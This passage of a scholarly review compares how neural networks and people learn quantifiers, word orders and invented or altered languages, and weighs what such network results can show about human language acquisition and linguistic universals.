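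The results for monotonicity and quantity only partly match the network results. People did no better on "at most 2" than on "between 3 and 6", and not significantly better than on "an even number of", but the LSTMs learned "at most 3" well before the non-monotone quantifier it was compared with. The experiment with adults therefore supports an advantage only for upward monotone quantifiers. Ramotowska and colleagues suggest that people struggle with displays in which no square is red. "At most 2 of the squares are red" is true of these displays, but people who had learned "at most 2" or "an even number of" judged them correctly only 50% of the time. They may have learned the meaning and then misjudged these displays. Nothing obvious would make an LSTM treat zero red squares differently from one or two.

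In the test of quantity, the advantage of "at least 3" was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how people had approached the task. People found "the first 3" and "the last 3" equally hard, whereas the LSTMs had far more trouble with "the last 3".

The phrases also differ in familiarity, which could affect how quickly people think of them. In a sample of about 5.5 million words of British English, "at least 3" appears 102 times, while "between 3 and 6" and "even number of" appear once each, so familiarity might explain some of the advantage for monotone meanings. It can't explain the other two results, because "the first 3" is almost four times as common as "at least 3", and "not only" is more than twice as common as "not all".

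### Conservativity, where people and networks differ

People clearly found "not all" easier than "not only", while networks learned them equally fast. Earlier experiments with people gave conflicting results. Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz ran the first in 2013. They showed 20 five-year-olds a fussy puppet that liked a card only if "gleeb girls are on the beach". For half the children, *gleeb* meant "not all", so the puppet liked cards with a girl who was not on the beach. For the other half, it meant "not only", so the puppet liked cards with a boy on the beach. The children watched an experimenter sort five cards, then sorted five themselves. Only the "not all" group did better than chance.

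In 2019 Spenader and de Villiers repeated the experiment with adults and found no evidence that the conservative meaning was easier. They also failed to reproduce the result with children. These studies had about ten people per meaning and very little training. In the repetitions hardly anyone seems to have learned either meaning, so they are weak evidence about which is easier.

Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou (2022), in *New evidence for the unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers*, used larger groups and avoided negative meanings, which children find harder to learn. They ran four experiments with about 60 adults each. "Gleeb of the circles are blue" meant either that all but one of the circles were blue (conservative) or that the circles outnumbered the blue things by one (non-conservative). Everyone saw the same 16 training pictures, and the screen showed the number of circles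 and the number of blue shapes. In the test, only people taught the conservative meaning did better than chance.

The same thing happened when the test sentences were about stars instead of colours, so the first group had not simply memorised what the pictures looked like. In the third experiment, the researchers told people the definition of *gleeb* and explained every example. After a five-minute break, the non-conservative group still did no better than chance.

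In the fourth experiment, *gleeb* was a verb. One group learned it from sentences like "The circles gleeb the blue circles" and the other from sentences like "The circles gleeb the blue shapes". Both groups did better than chance and did not differ significantly. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from using the non-conservative meaning as a quantifier. But the verb means "outnumber by one" in both groups, and only its object changes, so the experiment doesn't compare two meanings. It does show that people can learn "outnumber by one" when the sentence names both sets they have to count.

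The type of sentence seems to matter for "not all" and "not only" too. Ramotowska and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, which left out *of the*, found no difference between them. One explanation for the difference found with *of the* is that the human capacity for language excludes non-conservative quantifiers. Another is that English speakers know *only of the squares* is ungrammatical, so they never consider meanings like "only" for a word in that position. Experiments with English-speaking adults can't separate these explanations.

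It is also unclear whether people can learn "not only" as a quantifier at all. Ramotowska and colleagues conclude that they can, because two of the 46 people in that group got at least 10 of the 12 test questions right. But we would expect about one person to do that well if all 46 were guessing.

This mismatch is weaker evidence against the linking assumption than it looks, because the LSTMs' input treated the two sets alike and so contained nothing corresponding to the phrase *of the squares*. Networks that received the whole sentence might behave more like people.

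### Rules with gaps

Other experiments did not use an invented word. In *Connecting content and logical words*, Chemla, Buccola and Dautriche (2019) showed 63 adults rows of five coloured circles and asked them to work out a rule from feedback. Every rule accepted three of the six possible numbers of red circles. A monotone rule might accept 3, 4 or 5, a convex rule might accept 2, 3 or 4, and a rule with a gap might accept 1, 2 or 4. People trained until they got all six displays in a block right, which took an average of 28 trials for monotone rules, 58 for convex rules that were not monotone, and 91 for rules with a gap.

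The pattern fits the idea that gaps make rules hard, but the statistical evidence is weak. There were only nine people per rule, and the overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The rules with a gap also varied a lot. "1, 2 or 4" took 144 trials, while "0, 1 or 5" and "0, 4 or 5" took 67 and 61, about as many as the convex rules. Chemla and colleagues point out that "0, 1 or 5" is the exact opposite of the convex rule "2, 3 or 4", so someone who has worked out one can apply the other by swapping the two answer buttons. When the researchers regrouped the rules to account for this, the effect was highly significant, but they chose the new grouping after seeing the results.

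The same symmetry affects the original network experiment on monotonicity. "At least 6 or at most 2" is the negation of "between 3 and 5", which is convex. The two are probably about equally hard for an LSTM that answers true and false equally often, so that experiment could not show whether gaps in particular make a quantifier hard to learn.

Chemla and colleagues found better evidence of a human bias in the individual answers, where people tended to fill gaps whatever the rule was. People accepted a display 68% of the time if, in the same block, they had accepted both the display with one fewer red circle and the display with one more. The figure was 54% if they had accepted only one of these neighbours and 40% if they had accepted neither.

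Baboons show a similar pattern. In *Constraints on the lexicons of human languages have cognitive roots* (Chemla, Dautriche and colleagues, 2019), baboons learned to sort displays by the proportion of red. They learned convex rules, such as "between 40% and 80% red", more easily than non-convex ones, such as "around 30% red or 100% red". There were 14 baboons, and each learned every type of rule, according to slides by Dautriche, one of the researchers (*The primitive of semantics in human infants and baboons (Papio papio)*, 2024). The baboons learned monotone rules and other convex rules equally easily, whereas both people and networks tend to find monotone ones easier.

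Baboons have no language, so their preference for gapless categories can't come from words they already knew. This strongly supports a domain-general bias. The bias may just be a tendency to treat similar displays alike, which would also explain why networks have it.

People also have a way of dealing with gaps that the networks in the colour experiments lacked. If the same new word applies to things as different as a dog and a tree, people usually seem to assume that it is two words that sound the same, like the two English words *bat*, rather than one word meaning "dog or tree". A vocabulary can therefore contain such words without anyone having to learn a meaning with a gap.

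### Languages built from reusable parts

Lukas Galke, Yoav Ram and Limor Raviv compared people and networks on the same invented languages in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (2024). In a compositional language, parts of an expression stand for parts of its meaning, so someone who knows how to say "red circle" and "blue square" can work out how to say "red square". The invented languages described scenes with moving shapes and ranged from nearly unsystematic to highly compositional.

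People had already learned these languages in an earlier experiment. Galke and colleagues trained recurrent networks on them from scratch and also gave them to GPT-3.5, a large language model, as examples in its prompt. When a language was more compositional, both kinds of network named new scenes more systematically and their answers were more similar to people's.

Few other studies compare people and networks so directly, but their agreement is only weak evidence about human biases. In an unsystematic language, a learner cannot work out the name of a new scene from the words already learned, so any learner that can generalise at all would do better on the compositional languages. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on a vast amount of human language before the experiment, although the recurrent networks had not.

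### Word order

People prefer noun phrases that respect scope, with the adjective closest to the noun and the demonstrative furthest away. Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger tested this in 2014 by teaching English speakers an invented language in which modifiers came after the noun. The participants learned phrases with one modifier, like *dogs these* and *dogs fluffy*, but never saw two modifiers together. When they had to produce phrases with two, they could copy the English sequence (*dogs these fluffy*) or follow scope (*dogs fluffy these*), and they reliably preferred to follow scope. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* cites later work in which people showed the same preference even when their native language gave conflicting evidence.

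The networks in that paper shared this preference, but theirs was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, whereas people's is typically strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective. In the smallest network, the average preference for putting the demonstrative before the adjective was not significantly different from zero.

Researchers have also proposed word association as the source of the human preference, though it did not predict the networks' choices in individual pairs. If association is the source, the preference should be strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective, where the difference in association is greatest. The human results fit this prediction but the network results do not, so people and networks may prefer the same orders for different reasons.

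The two experiments also differ in whether the order that respects scope matched normal English order. The networks learned English, in which modifiers come before the noun, so the two orders were the same. Culbertson and Adger's participants had to choose between them. A closer comparison would train networks on text with every modifier after its noun.

Experiments on harmony, the tendency to put heads on the same side across phrases, show a clearer human preference. In 2012 Culbertson, Paul Smolensky and Géraldine Legendre taught English-speaking adults small languages in which the order of nouns, adjectives and numerals varied from phrase to phrase, but one pattern was the most common. People tended to use that pattern more consistently when it put adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. They resisted it when it put adjectives before the noun and numerals after, an order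 that is rare across languages. In 2015 Culbertson and Elissa Newport found a much stronger preference for harmony in children than in adults.

English puts both adjectives and numerals before the noun, so these learners may have favoured patterns that resembled English. In 2020, Culbertson and other colleagues therefore tested speakers of French and Hebrew, which put numerals before the noun but most adjectives after it. These speakers also preferred harmonic patterns.

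Networks show at most a weak version of people's preference for harmonic word orders. White and Cotterell's transformers did not favour harmony, and Xu and colleagues found only small advantages for harmonic orders in real text. However, those experiments mainly concerned verbs, prepositions and relative clauses, while the experiments with people concerned adjectives and numerals. Researchers have not yet tested people and networks on the same harmonic and mixed languages.

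Some human word order preferences may come from experience that text doesn't provide. Nearly all languages usually put the subject before the object, so they tend to mention whoever is doing something (the agent) before whoever it is done to. Dautriche describes an experiment in which 13 baboons watched one shape chase another and had to touch whichever one changed colour. They showed a preference for the chaser. If people also notice agents first, that might be why they mention them first. A network trained only on text has no visual experience of events, which could help explain why White and Cotterell's transformers did about as well on object-verb-subject languages as on subject-object-verb ones.

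### Rules that count words

Experiments on "impossible" rules are less informative about ease of learning than their prominence suggests. In the experiment by Musso, Moro and colleagues, German speakers learned the unreal Italian rules about as well as the real ones. One of the unreal rules placed the negation after the third word, whatever that word was. GPT-2 also learned counting rules, but somewhat less well than the control. On behaviour alone, counting was harder for the network than for these adults, the opposite of what we would expect from Chomsky's argument.

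Only the activity in Broca's area distinguished the two kinds of rule. A learning curve can't show whether networks have a similar difference, since it records only how well a network predicts. Researchers would need to compare a network's internal activity on phrase-based and counting rules that it has learned equally well.

The linguists Neil Smith, Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli and Jamal Ouhalla reported a different result in *Learning the Impossible* (1993). They taught Epun, an invented language that included rules they considered impossible in human languages, to Christopher, a man who could use more than a dozen languages but had great difficulty with many everyday tasks and scored poorly on tests of non-verbal reasoning. One rule marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence. Christopher learned much of Epun's ordinary grammar, but neither he nor a small comparison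 group of students learned the emphasis rule.

The researchers had expected the students to work out the rule as a puzzle, as people with ordinary reasoning skills presumably can. Perhaps people don't think of counting words while trying to learn a language. But the study involved one exceptional man and a few students, and its result is hard to reconcile with the German speakers' accuracy.

### Comparing the preferences

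| Systems compared | Networks | People | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward monotone and non-monotone quantifiers | monotone easier | monotone easier | yes |
| Downward monotone and non-monotone quantifiers | monotone easier | no clear difference | no |
| "At least 3" and "the first 3" or "the last 3" | "at least 3" easier | "at least 3" easier, though less clearly after controls | mostly |
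| Conservative and non-conservative quantifiers | no difference | conservative easier after *of the* | no, perhaps because of how researchers coded the scenes |
| Categories with and without gaps | gapless colour terms easier | gapless number rules easier, for baboons too | yes, but in different domains |
| More and less compositional languages | compositional easier | compositional easier | yes |
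| Modifier orders that do and don't respect scope | scope preferred, most for demonstrative with numeral | scope preferred, most for demonstrative with adjective | in direction only |
| Harmonic and mixed word orders | weak preference or none | harmonic preferred, more strongly by children | partly at best |
| Counting rules and ordinary rules | counting somewhat harder | one study found little difference, another found that people failed | unclear |

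Some of the network results have no matching experiment with people, including those for shuffled English and for the invented verbs *knopinion* and *wondows*. For the verbs, the closest is a 2022 experiment by Mora Maldonado, Culbertson and Wataru Uegaki, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe. Participants learned invented verbs combined with statements, then had to decide what the verbs meant when combined with questions. The experiment shows how people extend a verb's meaning, but not whether uniform verbs are easier to learn.

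The human results are also limited because adults already know English quantifiers. Ramotowska and colleagues tried to account for this by asking participants what they thought *gleeb* meant. Many had tried familiar words such as *most*, *half* or *none*. The researchers compared people who described the right meaning, people who described a wrong quantifier, and everyone else. The advantages for upward monotone and conservative meanings held after they controlled for these groups. But people who can't say what *gleeb* means still speak English, so the analysis can't remove the influence of their language.

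Infants and animals avoid this problem to different degrees, but researchers can usually test only a few of them. People also get much less training than networks, which see thousands of examples. Adults in the *gleeb* experiment had 84 training trials, and about half of those taught the easiest meaning scored below 10 out of 12. The human results therefore cover only the beginning of learning and are weak evidence of what people could eventually learn.

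The number of systems tested matters as much as the number of people. Testing a few pairs of quantifiers can show that people and networks agree on those pairs, but the linking assumption is about the whole order of difficulty. A stronger test would be to teach people dozens of the quantifiers that Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld generated for networks, then compare the difficulty rankings for people and networks item by item.

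Researchers could also compare the order in which children and networks learn parts of a real language. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, note that children learn these parts in a relatively stable order, while little is known about the order for language models. A "younger" model could be one trained on less text, on simpler text or with fewer passes through the same text, and it isn't obvious which would be the equivalent of a younger child.

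## Whether ease of learning explains which languages exist

Even if people found every rare system harder to learn than the common ones, that alone would not explain why the common ones are common. An explanation would also have to show how ease of learning for individuals leads to patterns across thousands of languages. In 1999 the linguist Simon Kirby called this the problem of linkage. Ziv and colleagues describe, and dispute, an argument that leaves out this step and goes straight from differences between learning curves to an account of which languages exist. By contrast, *One model for the learning of language* (2022) presents a very general learner but does not use it to make typological predictions. It points out that any open-ended learner must be able to acquire some unattested languages, because only finitely many are attested.

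A small calculation shows what the argument leaves out. Suppose every language has either pattern A or pattern B. In each generation, learners turn an A language into a B language with probability a, and a B language into an A language with probability b. In the long run, the share of languages with pattern B settles at

a / (a + b)

If a is 2% and b is 1%, two thirds of languages have B in the long run. If a is 2% and b is 0.1%, the share is 95%, so rare errors can produce a near-universal if they mostly go one way. How long this takes depends on the rates. With rates of 2% and 1%, the distance from the long-run share halves every 23 generations. With rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, it halves every 230 generations, or nearly 6,000 years.

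A learning curve measures how long a network takes to learn B from good examples of B. It does not measure how often a learner who hears A ends up with B, so it provides neither a nor b.

### Passing a quantifier down 300 generations

Iterated learning can simulate the missing step from ease of learning to which languages exist. Earlier work found that a single network learns monotone quantifiers sooner than non-monotone ones. In *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested whether a chain of networks would end up with monotone quantifiers.

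Their scenes always contained ten objects of the relevant kind, say ten dots, each of them red or not. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scenes, and a quantifier is simply a list of the scenes in which it is true. Each network knew one quantifier. It had ten inputs, two layers of 16 units, and one output for the probability that the quantifier was true of the scene. The simulation ran as follows:

1. Ten networks with random weights make up the starting generation. Their answers are close to arbitrary, so their quantifiers usually have a low degree of monotonicity.
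2. Ten new networks, also with random weights, make up the next generation. Each gets one parent, picked at random from the generation before.
3. The parent judges a random sample of scenes as true or false, and the child trains on those judgements.
4. The child then judges a new sample for the next generation, mistakes included, and the cycle repeats for 300 generations.

The researchers tried samples of 200, 512, 715 and 1,024 judgements, let each child go through its sample either four or eight times, and ran every combination 20 times. Monotone quantifiers spread quickly only with an intermediate amount of training. With a small sample and few passes, the children learned too little and mostly kept the behaviour of their random starting weights. With the most training, they copied their parents so accurately that the quantifiers hardly changed. Nobody knows which settings correspond to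 a human child, and the researchers give sample size and number of passes no separate psychological interpretation.

About 79% of the perfectly monotone winning quantifiers depended on a single object and meant something like "dot number 3 is red" or its opposite. Such a meaning works like a proper name and violates the quantity universal. A network can learn it by copying one of its ten inputs.

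In a second experiment, the researchers therefore shuffled the dots in each scene before the child saw it, while keeping the parent's answer, so that only the number of red dots could carry information from parent to child. Most chains settled either on quantifiers that were true, or false, of nearly every scene, or on quantifiers with a vague threshold, for example false of most scenes with fewer than four red dots and true of most scenes with more. Shuffling alone cannot explain these thresholds, because only 22 of the 2,048 quantifiers that depend solely on the number of red dots out of ten are monotone. This is the better evidence that the networks' bias can shape a vocabulary, though the shuffling itself imposed the quantity universal.

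However, the thresholds at the very ends of the scale, those of *some*, *all* and *no*, never evolved. "All the dots are red" is true of only one scene in 1,024, so a random sample of 512 has at least an even chance of omitting that scene, leaving the child nothing to learn the word from. This may be due more to the simulation than to learning, since people come across situations in which all or none of the things are red far more often than that.

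### Understanding a language without being able to speak it well

In iterated learning, each generation learns from the output of the previous one, but most experiments on altered English did not examine what the models produce. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) did so in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, training GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English. They tested two possible reasons why no such language exists. Learners might fail to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or they might fail to produce good sentences.

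The models' performance on BLiMP's minimal pairs declined only gradually as the languages got stranger, and the decline depended on information locality. Their production was much worse, with substantially fewer high-quality sentences than usual, especially at greater lengths. Janarthan and colleagues conclude that failed transmission plausibly links the models' behaviour to the absence of these languages.

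Accumulating errors would explain why length matters. If a speaker gets each word wrong with probability e, the chance of getting through n words without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 90% for ten words and 74% for thirty. With 5%, it is 60% and 21%. A model that is only slightly worse at each word can therefore be much worse at long sentences. Most of this difference doesn't show up in a test where the model chooses between two finished sentences.

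This is a more convincing link than a gap in perplexity, because a child whose parents speak in broken sentences learns from worse data than the parents did. But the effect depends on how errors are distributed across speakers. Each network in the quantifier simulation had one parent, while a real child hears many speakers, whose mistakes may cancel out if they differ. Failed transmission would also explain only why shuffled English could not last, not why nobody ever started speaking it.

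### Efficient communication

The main rival account attributes universals to the demands of using a language. On this view, a vocabulary has a complexity (roughly, how much its speakers must store) and a communicative cost (how uncertain listeners remain after hearing a word). Reducing one tends to raise the other. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) gives the example of Turkish, which has *sen* for addressing one person and *siz* for a group, while English has *you* for both.

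Suppose that speakers address one person three quarters of the time, and ignore the polite use of *siz*. Without help from the context, an English listener who hears *you* is left with

−(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits

of uncertainty about the number of people, and a Turkish listener with none. English has one word to store and Turkish has two. Neither beats the other on both counts, so both can be efficient. A language with two words for "you" that speakers used interchangeably would be as complex as Turkish and as vague as English. The hypothesis predicts that languages avoid systems like that one.

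The two accounts often predict the same thing. A colour term without gaps is easier to learn, and it is also easier for a listener to interpret, because a guess near the middle of the category is never far off. The 2026 paper on systematicity even treats learnable patterns as part of what makes communication efficient. When the predictions match, counting how many languages have a pattern cannot show which pressure is responsible. The accounts make different predictions in at least three cases.

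The clearest example of a language that is very easy to learn but useless is one with a single word for everything. Kirby and colleagues reported in 2015 that languages tend to become more like this when learning is the only pressure on them. In the first quantifier experiment, the networks' languages almost never did. Networks start out noisy, whereas the simulated learners in earlier work preferred simple languages from the start. But in the second experiment, one of the two common outcomes was quantifiers that were nearly always true or nearly always false.

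The quantifier networks favoured middling thresholds, while earlier models of communication favoured extreme ones, since a word that is true of few situations gives the listener more information. Languages do have words with extreme thresholds, such as *all* and *no*, which is evidence that communication shapes quantifiers, or at least that ease of learning is not the only pressure on them.

Neither ease of memorising nor the trade-off described above explains why English has so many number words. A language could name every number with just two words, "one" and "plus". These should be easy to memorise and would leave the listener in no doubt about which number was meant, but "seven" would take thirteen words to say. Denić and Szymanik (2024), in *Recursive Numeral Systems Optimize the Trade-off Between Lexicon Size and Average Morphosyntactic Complexity*, propose that languages balance the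 number of stored words against the average complexity of the expressions people build from them. They studied the numeral systems of 128 languages and found them close to the best possible balance. The fit is good, but it required adding a new quantity to the trade-off. If researchers can choose different quantities for each domain, the efficiency account becomes hard to refute.

### Are some real languages harder for networks?

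In 1899 the linguist Henry Sweet remarked that testing whether all languages are equally hard to learn would require knowing all of them equally well. Language models seem to remove that obstacle, and researchers have used them to compare hundreds of real languages.

Koplenig and Wolfer (2023), in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, expected widely spoken languages to be easier. One reason was the linguistic niche hypothesis, which holds that languages with many speakers become simpler because they also have many adult learners. Their first study covered 1,293 languages. Their second used 5,000 verses of the New Testament in 504 languages and 15,000 verses of the Old Testament in 138. They trained seven models, from simple programs that look only at the last few symbols to transformers, on growing portions of each text. A language counted as harder if its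 model kept improving a lot with more text, since that meant the model had not yet learned what it needed.

Languages with more speakers were harder for nearly every model to learn, and the effect remained after controls for shared ancestry and geography. The exception was the smaller transformer, which showed no significant effect on the shorter New Testament texts, perhaps because it had too little to learn from. After the correction for ancestry, the number of speakers typically explained about 8% of the variation in difficulty in the New Testament texts and 22% in the Old Testament texts.

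Koplenig and Wolfer caution that this result may not apply to people. It is also a poor test of whether ease of learning shapes languages, since languages gain speakers through conquest and trade. *Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency* (Koplenig, Wolfer and colleagues, 2025) found that the languages of larger communities tend to be less predictable symbol by symbol but need fewer symbols for the same message. The study used more than 6,500 documents in over 2,000 languages, according to the Leibniz Institute for the German Language. Difficulty scores may miss this tradeoff, since a model that predicts each symbol badly may have less trouble with the message as a whole.

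Word structure is the other much-studied source of difficulty. Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it tends to add a separate ending for each piece of grammatical information. *Arabaları*, "the cars" as an object, consists of *araba* (car), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). Fusional languages combine several pieces in one ending, as English does with the *-s* of *barks*, which marks present tense, third person and singular.

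Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, compared 1,989 models covering 252 languages. With equal numbers of training tokens, perplexity was higher for agglutinative languages than for fusional ones, even after they accounted for language families. They then turned to models whose developers had given each language an amount of text proportional to the bytes it needs to express the same content. The averages were now 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that unequal amounts of data, not word structure, explain most of the gap. (The published t-statistic of 1.18 implies a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.)

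Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) reject that conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The second set of models differed from the first in languages, tokenisers and vocabulary size as well as in the amount of text, and any of these differences could have shrunk the gap. A p-value of 0.077 also means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 13 attempts, which is weak evidence that there is no gap. They also argue that a language's word structure partly determines how many bytes it needs, so adjusting for bytes may remove the effect under study.

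Poelman and colleagues hypothesize that a language is harder to predict when its tokens have more possible continuations within a word. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, a Finnish token had an average of 7.1 different continuations within a word and an English one 2.1. The researchers have not yet tested the hypothesis against the perplexities of trained models. An older result counts against any simple link between word structure and difficulty. When Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) tested 69 languages in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, they could not reproduce their earlier finding that complex word forms make a language harder to model. Simpler statistics, such as vocabulary size, predicted difficulty better.

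Vocabulary also mattered more than grammatical type when Mayer Martins and colleagues shuffled ten European languages. As a group, languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were not significantly more robust to shuffling than languages with stricter order, such as English and French (p = 0.55). They should have been more robust if learning pressures explained why their word order is freer. The statistics of each language's words and word pieces predicted the damage from shuffling well.

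### Why these gaps are awkward

Children master all of these languages, so differences in machine difficulty are a problem for using a network as a proxy for a child. If high perplexity means that a system is hard for people, GPT-2's scores imply that real Arabic is harder than English shuffled in groups of three. Arnett and Bergen point out that adults become equally competent whatever their language's word structure, and that children tend to acquire complex endings early when the endings are regular and transparent. The networks may even rank such languages in the opposite order of difficulty from children.

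One response is that the gaps between real languages come from tokenisers, scripts and unequal data, and have little to do with learning. But similar artefacts could then explain some of the gaps between real and altered languages. The difference between agglutinative and fusional languages in the adjusted models is about 8%, close to the 10% that partial reversal added to GPT-2's perplexity on English. Defenders of the altered-language experiments can reply that an altered corpus keeps the same content and nearly the same words as its original, so most artefacts cancel out. This is a reasonable reply, but it supports using the proxy only for closely matched systems. It doesn't justify ranking Finnish against English, or inferring from such a ranking which types of language should be rare.

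Children can also master two languages equally well without finding them equally easy to learn. Dutch children took longer to learn *op* and *aan* than English-speaking children took to learn *on*, though both groups eventually succeeded. Finnish children may likewise find some parts of their language harder and others easier, so that the overall difficulty is about the same as for other languages. A single perplexity score for a whole language cannot show these differences because it combines all the parts.

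## What network results can show about human learners

Suppose that networks do learn some human-like systems more easily than invented ones, as the evidence on quantifiers and shuffled English suggests. Researchers have drawn four kinds of conclusion about people from such results, or from their absence:

- Sufficiency: if a learner without language-specific biases prefers human-like systems, people don't need such biases to have the same preference.
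- Measurement: networks gauge how difficult the systems themselves are, for people as well as for machines.
- Disqualification: a network that easily learns languages no child could acquire is not a model of people.
- Refinement: researchers can change networks until they separate possible from impossible languages, and whatever change works becomes a hypothesis about people.

Much of this argument took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which in 2026 published Futrell and Mahowald's article on language models alongside commentaries by critics and supporters. Futrell and Mahowald replied to the commentaries in April 2026.

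### Sufficiency and the selection of today's networks

Xu and colleagues set out the sufficiency argument most fully. Transformers handle images and protein sequences as well as text, so their learning biases are presumably domain-general. If they learn harmonic word orders more easily than disharmonic ones, domain-general biases can produce at least part of that preference. People might still have a bias specific to language, but their preference for harmonic orders would be weaker evidence for it.

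Xu and colleagues argue that the opposite result would also have been informative. If transformers had learned the languages well without any preference for harmony, that would have shown that biases can be enough for learning a language without producing the preference. A mechanism unique to people, possibly one specific to language, would then have seemed more likely.

Futrell and Mahowald question one explanation of universals, the features that languages share. Linguists used to reason that nobody could learn a language from examples unless something limited the grammars they considered, and that the same limits might explain universals. Neural networks can represent a vast range of patterns that no language has, yet they still learn languages. Anyone who still explains universals by built-in limits has to assume that people have limits that learning does not require. Futrell and Mahowald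 consider this hypothesis viable but less elegant. Its defenders can answer that limits may be what allows children to learn from so little language.

Both versions depend on calling networks domain-general. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz doubt that the label means much. They point out that every learner can consider only a fixed set of hypotheses and that every network design has its own biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that by this standard all learners are restricted and domain-specific, so the terms no longer distinguish anything. In the usual sense, a learner is domain-general if its biases do not confine it to language.

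Chemla and Nefdt raise a more serious problem, which is that transformers were selected for their success with language. Over several decades, companies and universities have tried an enormous number of designs and kept those that scored best on tests of language. Chemla and Nefdt call the process dual optimisation, because training adjusts the weights of a single network while engineers select among designs, much as natural selection acts on a species. The surviving designs may suit human language very well even though nobody wrote a rule of grammar into them, so their success can't show that an arbitrary general learner would succeed. To show that, researchers would have to sample designs at random from those without a bias for language and train them on what children hear. Chemla and Nefdt know of no such attempt.

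This objection is stronger for some preferences than for others. It hardly applies to the quantifier experiments. The LSTM dates from 1997, and no engineer chose among designs by how fast they learned "at least 4" from coded scenes. The objection applies more to shuffled English. Engineers want designs that predict text well, so selection may have rewarded a bias towards information locality. But a design that learns ordinary English well won't necessarily learn altered versions less well. More layers or a better training method could help with both, and GPT-2 learned reversed English almost as well as the original.

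Chemla and Nefdt also question the evidence from images and proteins. One large network could contain separate parts for separate tasks, so its success at several tasks does not show that it learns them all in the same way. This is a good point about a single trained network, but it matters less for Xu and colleagues' networks, which began with random weights and learned only from text.

Selection may also have favoured English. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bjarki Ármannsson and two colleagues argue that years of tuning on English text can fit networks to the structure of English, and they cite studies in which networks showed a bias towards English-like grammars. The results of Xu and colleagues only partly fit this argument. Real English had an advantage in perplexity that real Japanese lacked, but both languages had an advantage on minimal pairs.

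### Networks as measuring instruments

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use neural networks to measure how easy each conceivable meaning is to learn. Researchers can train networks on far more meanings than they could teach to volunteers, and networks have no native language to interfere.

How easily a network learns a language may depend on the network's design as well as on the language. GPT-2 learned to count tokens more easily than words, which people probably would not, and LSTMs and transformers differed in which invented word orders they learned more easily.

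Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's invariance thesis covers only natural sets of meanings. They argue that alternative measures, such as formula length, are less stable than ease of learning by networks. The length of a formula changes with the choice of operators, whereas the ranking of quantifiers was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers.

That stability is a good reason to think the ranking doesn't reflect the quirks of one design. It is a weaker reason to apply the ranking to people, because two networks trained by similar methods on similar codes could differ from people in the same way. Researchers need to check the ranking against human learners, and so far they have done so for only a handful of quantifiers. Adults' results matched the networks' for "at least 3", but adults found "at most 2" no easier than "between 3 and 6".

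Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik hope eventually to reverse the method and infer human biases from the regions of meaning that the world's languages favour. This could bring back the circularity that Gentner and Bowerman tried to avoid, because if ease of learning is inferred from how common a meaning is, it can't explain why that meaning is common. Researchers could avoid this by inferring the biases from one domain, such as colour, and testing them on another, such as kinship.

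### Does learning an impossible language disqualify a network?

Chomsky and other critics argue that networks readily learn certain languages that children cannot acquire. They infer that networks lack whatever limits people, and that a network's success with English therefore reveals nothing about how people learn it.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* concludes that networks lack the human biases that support language acquisition. Ziv and colleagues drew much the same conclusion after finding that, across nine languages, networks learned the original more easily than the altered version only about half the time.

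In their April 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald dispute the last step, arguing that language models need not share every human bias, or learn only human languages, to be informative. They think the useful question is which languages are hard for a network to learn and what that pattern shows about the biases that help with language. They add that people may not pass the test either, citing the German speakers who learned the unreal Italian rules.

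The critics' best answer is that those learners were adults solving a puzzle. *Large language models are not about natural language* maintains that children cannot acquire rules based on linear order, such as a rule about the third word, and that networks detect them easily. The evidence about children is indirect. It comes from rules that they could have inferred from ordinary speech but apparently did not.

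The critics' own reasoning exposes another weakness in the last step. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* holds that networks learn "in just the way one would expect" of models without human-like innate biases. This treats the network as a control, a learner without the bias, whose behaviour indicates what the bias contributes in people. Xu and colleagues reason the same way about the result they did not get. If networks learned impossible languages as easily as English, they would be poor models of a child but useful evidence that children have something the networks lack.

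Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, imagines aliens who have learned to write human language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer with dolphins who study how sharks catch prey. Sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes, but the dolphins would still learn what catching prey requires and which of their own assumptions about it were too narrow. They would not learn how dolphins do it. By analogy, it is easier to use networks to refute a claim that language learning must work in a certain way than to support a claim about how it does work in people.

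Chemla and Nefdt offer the critics evidence that doesn't depend on an invented language. A model trained on text will complete *The capital city of France is*, and researchers can search by computer for the string of tokens that, when it replaces the English words, makes the model give the most correct capitals. These strings, called autoprompts, work better than the English wording but are nonsense to people. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that a model learning English also learns a "secret language", which would count as an impossible one.

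This shows that networks extend their training data in ways that people do not, but it is less clear whether it shows that they have learned another language. Researchers find autoprompts by searching for strings that exploit a particular model. A string can trigger the right answer even if the model would assign it a low probability and never produce it, and probability is the closest thing a language model has to a judgement of grammar.

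### How much language, and what kind

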